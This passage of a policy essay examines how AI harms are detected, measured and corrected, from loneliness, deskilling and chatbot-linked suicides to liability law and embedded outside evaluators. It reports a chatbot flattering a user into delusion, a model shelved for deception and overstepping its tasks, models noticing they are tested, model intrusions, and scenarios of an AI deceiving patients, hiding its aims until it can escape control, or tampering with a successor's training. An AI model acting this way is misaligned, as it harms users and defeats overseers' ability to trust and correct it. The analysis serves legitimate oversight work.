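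A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries also leaves cause and effect unclear. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup says its findings can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users did too.

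The evidence for brief relief is therefore stronger than the evidence for lasting harm, but the trials were too short to detect friendships fading over a year. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research on social media posts in which users of AI companions described emotional support but also expressed several kinds of distress more often. A year-long trial could settle much of this while most young people still don't use AI as a companion. It would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for social media experiments.

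### Losing a skill

A doctor who gets used to working with AI may become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

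Clinics judge colonoscopies partly by how often the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

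The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not be the cause. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI. The doctors also became much busier, doing 1,382 examinations (with and without AI) in the second period, 74% more than in the first. When they used AI in that period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before AI was introduced. AI usually helps doctors find more, so either they had lost a great deal of skill within three months or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, had lowered the rate.

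Without such records, the harm could take many years to appear. If a doctor misses an adenoma and it becomes cancer a decade later, nobody will connect it to the software. Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014) found that each percentage-point increase in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. At that rate, a six-point fall in detection would be associated with about a 20% higher risk.

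Experiments with people who are still learning give better evidence about cause. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly chose which of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students could use a chatbot while practising mathematics. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when students who had used it took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

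These experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, but professional judgement develops over years. Williams and Scurrell say that nobody has systematically documented this kind of loss in people starting their careers. The loss may not matter in every job. Few people are worse off because they can't do long division, but a doctor who can't spot a growth without AI also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

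The problem will become harder to study as AI spreads. METR's software developers were already reluctant to do tasks without AI, and a hospital may soon consider it unethical to switch the AI off for a comparison. Before introducing AI, hospitals could record how well doctors perform without it. But few hospitals seem likely to have the data they need. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

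### Jobs for young workers

Governments and payroll companies already count jobs, so researchers can study employment without data from AI companies. Researchers still disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 paper, which used American payroll records, had put the relative decline at 13%. The gap compares two groups, so it isn't the share of jobs lost. If employment fell from 100 to 85 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 105 in the others, the gap would be 19%, although employment in exposed occupations had fallen by only 15%. Some of the young people missing from those occupations might be working in the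 others.

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A drop in hiring can take time to show up in headcount. If an occupation replaces a tenth of its workers each year, a 10% cut in hiring shrinks its workforce by only 1% in the first year.

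Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slump. AI could have made the slump worse in exposed jobs, but any effect was too small to stand out.

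The timing makes AI's share of the blame hard to estimate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a long hiring spree. Those companies would probably have hired fewer junior programmers anyway. Researchers also usually count a job as exposed when AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not the employer uses AI. If many employers in the exposed group don't use it, the comparison will understate the effect at those that do.

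Together, the American and French results make some effect on young people's hiring plausible, but not a general loss of jobs. Waiting for certainty could harm those affected. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

Even if AI turns out to be the reason fewer graduates get junior jobs, a company whose product does junior work well has not taken a safety shortcut, and more testing would not have prevented the harm. A graduate who never gets an interview can't show which company's AI was responsible, let alone sue. Any correction would have to come from employers or from government policy, such as support for training.

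### Suicide and delusions

Statistics are even less likely to reveal suicides that a chatbot has caused. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, another 720 people would die, and nobody could detect the increase in national death records.

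ChatGPT saves its conversations, and after 16-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025, his parents found months of messages in which he had discussed suicide with the chatbot. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the conversations continued. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before a rival product from Google. If this is true, it is a clear example of a company cutting safety testing short because of competition.

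OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Both sides relied on the same conversations. Unlike a relative risk, a transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person, but it can't show what that person would have done otherwise. Transcripts from lawsuits also can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, because people a chatbot has helped have no reason to sue.

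Transcripts can reveal more about delusions, because they show a belief developing. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later used OpenAI's own tools for detecting unhealthy conversations to analyse 200 of the chatbot's messages, and found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. Brooks has sued OpenAI.

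OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, reported that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

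Lawsuits have multiplied since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Proof of deception could be enough for the states to win, as in the New Mexico case against Meta.

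OpenAI changed the product well before any of the state suits. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued, and updated its main model in October to respond better to people in distress. It later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter rules to teenagers, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The parental controls came 16 months after GPT-4o's release but only five months after Adam Raine's death. That was quick for a harm with such a high background rate, probably in large part because the conversations had been saved.

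Withdrawing a chatbot can itself distress people who have become attached to it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, found steady growth in Reddit posts about grief after companies discontinued AI companions. A company that discovers a harmful form of dependence may therefore need to change the product gradually, which slows its response.

### Counting harm against use

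Saved conversations help only after someone reads them, which usually happens after a tragedy. To find a pattern sooner, analysts need to know how often conversations go wrong and how many take place. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out a method and applies it to self-harm.

The analyst begins with a precise question. When people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations did it encourage these or fail to discourage them? The analyst then estimates, for 2024 and 2025, the number of such conversations (the exposure) and the number that went wrong (the harm). Dividing the harm by the exposure gives the risk per conversation. The method classifies the harm as "escalating" if exposure and risk are both rising, and as "mitigating" if exposure is rising but risk is falling.

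News reports were little help with the estimates. One database had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary. They used company figures instead. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each month, assumed that OpenAI's 0.15% applied to all of them, and multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI's ratings classed as undesirable. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

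| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations that went wrong | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Risk per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, an increase of 1.6 million, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Anyone looking at just one of these figures could mistake the increase for a sign that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, or miss it entirely because the risk fell.

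The apparent improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models in deliberately difficult conversations. If 60% of real conversations had still gone wrong in 2025, 7.2 million would have gone wrong and there would have been no improvement. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even with fairly modest allowances for error, the researchers' model gives only a 59% chance that "mitigating" is the right label.

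*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from the way health agencies track epidemics. It places each type of harm in one of six phases, which range from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. Analysts correct incident counts for late reporting, divide by exposure, adjust for media attention and then look for lasting changes in the rate. The suggested response depends on the phase, such as closer monitoring for a rare harm or compulsory reporting for a spreading one.

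The researchers tested this on self-driving cars, using California's compulsory collision reports as a check. Press reports were a very poor substitute for them. Monthly counts of incidents in the press and of reported collisions had a correlation of only 0.12. The phases based on each source agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that experts have to judge the phase themselves, using the statistics as one source among several. That adds a subjective step, and for chatbots the experts would have no records comparable to California's data on collisions and miles driven.

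### Asking users

User reports could supply some of the missing evidence. Dai and colleagues' method compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. They tested how quickly it would have detected the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that COVID-19 vaccines occasionally caused, mostly in young men. They ran their tests on the reports in the order they arrived, and the tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. Even the slowest version would have identified them by 20 April 2021, about four months after vaccination began in the United States.

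The same tests could show whether teenagers make up a larger share of a chatbot's harm reports than of its users. But the vaccine analysts already knew to look for myocarditis, and they had government figures on who had been vaccinated. Only the AI company can say how many of its users are teenagers, and even it may have to guess.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose permanent systems for reporting problems with a particular AI product. They point out that OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery because users' complaints spread widely online, and that complaints about less entertaining faults might not spread. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead search public posts for complaints that nobody has submitted formally. Their software flagged 575,000 of 5.7 million Reddit posts as being about AI harms, but about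 30% of the flagged posts in a sample they checked were not. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American, so the posts are better for discovering new kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are.

All of these methods work only if people recognise that something is wrong. Brooks could not have reported a delusion while he still believed it. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI companion every evening may never connect it with seeing less of her friends, and a doctor may not know that his detection rate has fallen.

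### What developers can see

AI companies can look for harm in users' conversations instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations and uses Claude to describe each group, which can reveal uses and problems that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's researchers ran automated checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional attachment, in the same project as the MIT trial. A company can also see which version of a model each person used, so frequent updates are less of an obstacle to detecting harm.

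Automated checks work poorly for rare problems. OpenAI estimates that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal intent. Suppose a program detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it will flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight is correct. If the company then adjusts the program, the number of flagged users may change a great deal even though the number who show signs of suicidal intent has not.

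Conversations also don't show what happened to the user afterwards. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to a rival chatbot or died. To find out, a company would have to survey its users or, with their consent, link its records to medical ones, much as Sentinel uses insurers' records to check the safety of drugs.

Developers could get much better evidence by running experiments. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find the 6,300 people per group needed for a year-long trial measuring loneliness. It could randomly assign some of them a less flattering model or reminders to take a break, and ask everyone about their friendships and mood every few months. But the results could help people who sue the company, as Meta's research did.

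The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* uses PFAS, the chemicals in products such as raincoats and food packaging, to show the danger of leaving such evidence with the manufacturer. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. An AI company could likewise publish only its reassuring findings, and outsiders would have no way to check them.

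Regulators could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to publish how many people of each age use each model, and to let independent researchers test the classifiers behind figures such as OpenAI's 0.15%. EU rules already require some developers to collect and analyse data after release. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the rules don't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could report the same harm in ways that nobody can compare.

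## AI harms that might give no earlier warning

Suppose an AI system helps a terrorist group release a new virus, or escapes its developer's control and shuts down power grids in several countries. The harm would be acute and, like a plane crash, noticeable without statistics. But when regulators ground an aircraft after a crash, they protect everyone who would have flown on it later. An AI catastrophe could kill millions of people in a single event, before anyone could correct the product.

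### Why correction would come too late

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, calls such events black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that market forces probably won't deal with these risks, because AI developers don't bear the cost of harm to society as a whole and so have little reason to pay for adequate safeguards. Some of Kolt's examples, such as AI systems subtly manipulating a society's values, are diffuse harms. After a sudden catastrophe, the developer's responsibility might be obvious, but the developer still couldn't pay for the damage.

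A company worth $500 billion might release a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so it would be well worth spending $10 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. But like the sleeping pill's maker, the company can't lose more than it is worth. Its own expected loss is only $500,000, a twentieth of the safeguard's cost. That loss would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times worse. Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because no insurer could pay $100 trillion either.

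Rapid progress also leaves less time to act on a warning. Kolt points out that larger models can gain new abilities unexpectedly, and that harms can appear just as suddenly. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At double the speed, a four-month delay in responding allows as much progress as eight months did before.

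The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been available for four years, but even if the risk were 50% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of four years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without one to show that the risk was below 1% a year. The models also change every few months, so the record of earlier models may not apply to newer ones.

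With markets and courts this weak, preventing these harms depends mostly on regulation. In 2024 Kolt thought that the EU's AI Act and similar proposals dealt mainly with immediate risks. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. But a regulator still needs some evidence that a particular model is too dangerous.

### Whether smaller failures would come first

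Narayanan and Kapoor think visible failures made self-driving companies careful, and they expect AI systems to show signs of danger in time for people to act. They argue that people won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early, when its mistakes could do little harm. They also think organisations will take decades to adopt AI fully, which would leave time to correct it.

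The DC-10 crash near Paris and the second 737 MAX crash both followed similar warnings from earlier failures, but neither warning led to an adequate repair in time.

Warnings are much less useful if people need many of them before they act. Suppose small failures are 100 times as common as catastrophes and both happen at random. The chance that a small failure comes first is then 99%. But if it takes 20 small failures to get the problem fixed, the chance that a catastrophe happens before the twentieth is 18%.

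People may also misread the small failures, as Anthropic did when it first treated its models' 2026 intrusions as closer to operational mistakes. Or a developer may stop the specific behaviour that led to the trouble without fixing its underlying cause.

The catastrophe may also be unlike any earlier harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it struggles to recruit patients honestly, tricks or pressures people into taking part. The patients are hurt, and the developer learns that its system will deceive people. But a system that better understood its own situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. By behaving well, it would earn the trust that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold from unreliable systems.

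Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk speculative, meaning we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but further research might tell us. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, instead compares the risk from AI to the risk of nuclear war, where more observations won't remove the uncertainty. It also argues that AI could spread gradually and still end up unlike any earlier technology.

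The asteroid comparison seems too hopeful, because astronomers measure a path that doesn't change, while AI developers keep building new models. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is a strong reason to investigate near misses, which are among the few observations that could reduce the uncertainty.

### Making near misses expensive

If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, a court could make it pay earlier. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's losses. They would apply when a smaller accident suggested that the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. The patients in the clinical trial would recover their losses as usual, and the developer would also pay for the risk it had taken with everyone else. According to a commentary from the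 Institute for Law & AI, nobody could enforce a judgment after a catastrophe, so courts have to impose liability after near misses like these.

The aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In the example above, the expected harm from a catastrophe was $100 million. If the same system has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that injures a few people, a simple version of the calculation is:

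punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm / chance of a near miss = $100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

A 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer would now have good reason to buy the $10 million safeguard.

US law doesn't currently allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: the injured person has to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. For a near miss that did $20 million of harm, Weil's approach would require punitive damages of 500 times the ordinary damages. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability and loosen the limits on punitive damages. He would also make developers buy more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to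 the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

The scheme stops working when near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the damages would have to be $10 trillion, 20 times what the company is worth. Weil accepts that liability can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents, and is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about other disasters.

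A developer might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it adds a filter that catches most attempts to deceive patients, cutting the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% but leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Its expected liability falls from $100 million to $10 million, unless the court knows to raise the damages tenfold. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk rise and fall together.

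That is sensible in principle, but courts would have to estimate a risk that researchers can't yet measure. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the damages could be $10 billion or $10 million, so both sides in a lawsuit would have an enormous incentive to distort the estimate. Weil says most of his critics doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that such a law could pass, and that few object to the reasoning itself. But estimating the risk seems a more serious problem than he suggests.

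Large damages would also give developers another reason to hide near misses or avoid looking for them. The victims Anthropic contacted after the 2026 intrusions had not noticed them, so they could not have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. And if a near miss injures nobody, there may be nobody who can sue. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better if someone other than the developer could find these incidents.

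### Stopping a model before release

Tests can give a warning without anyone getting hurt. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

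This was the easiest correction of these cases. No customer had the model, so there was nothing to recall. It is also good evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes give up speed for safety. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. OpenAI had also judged the flattering version of GPT-4o ready for release. Outsiders may never know if a company quietly lowers its standard so that a model passes.

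This signal is weaker when models recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026).

Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and during that time a model with harmful aims could interfere with its successor's training. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors everything its models do, which testing the model alone can't show.

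### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made a similar promise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

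Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started working under these terms. The six evaluators have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a report by Dmytro Sizov for InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are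 clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
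| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

All three evaluators can tell the public if redactions affected their work. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these limits, because Apollo Research thinks those are the models outsiders most need to examine. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be enough to get a problem fixed. But customers, courts and most regulators can't respond to a danger they never hear about. METR's work at OpenAI may reveal more because, according to Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities in looking for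 misbehaviour in the company's largest run of one type of training.

Even when evaluators get generous access, the public may be unable to check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. Bot Mutiny reports that the work began in August, which may explain the difference.

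Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it is powerless because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders.

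Still, METR doesn't take payment from Anthropic, and some of its published work has been unflattering. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at each company, that found new weaknesses in the systems meant to catch misbehaving AI agents. Anthropic also found its January intrusion only because it was collecting records for METR. Evaluators without legal powers can therefore speed up detection, even if they can't make the company respond.

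Anthropic does pay Accenture, another of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Warnings from inside

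Employees may notice a danger before any evaluator does, but they can warn others only if they feel able to talk about it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR.

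Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect some information, including details that could help criminals misuse its models. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now think that a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, some will say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

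That would make the new evaluations less useful, since evaluators often rely on employees to tell them where to look. Apollo Research can at least say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can investigate it, but it doesn't protect them for telling an outside evaluator such as METR.
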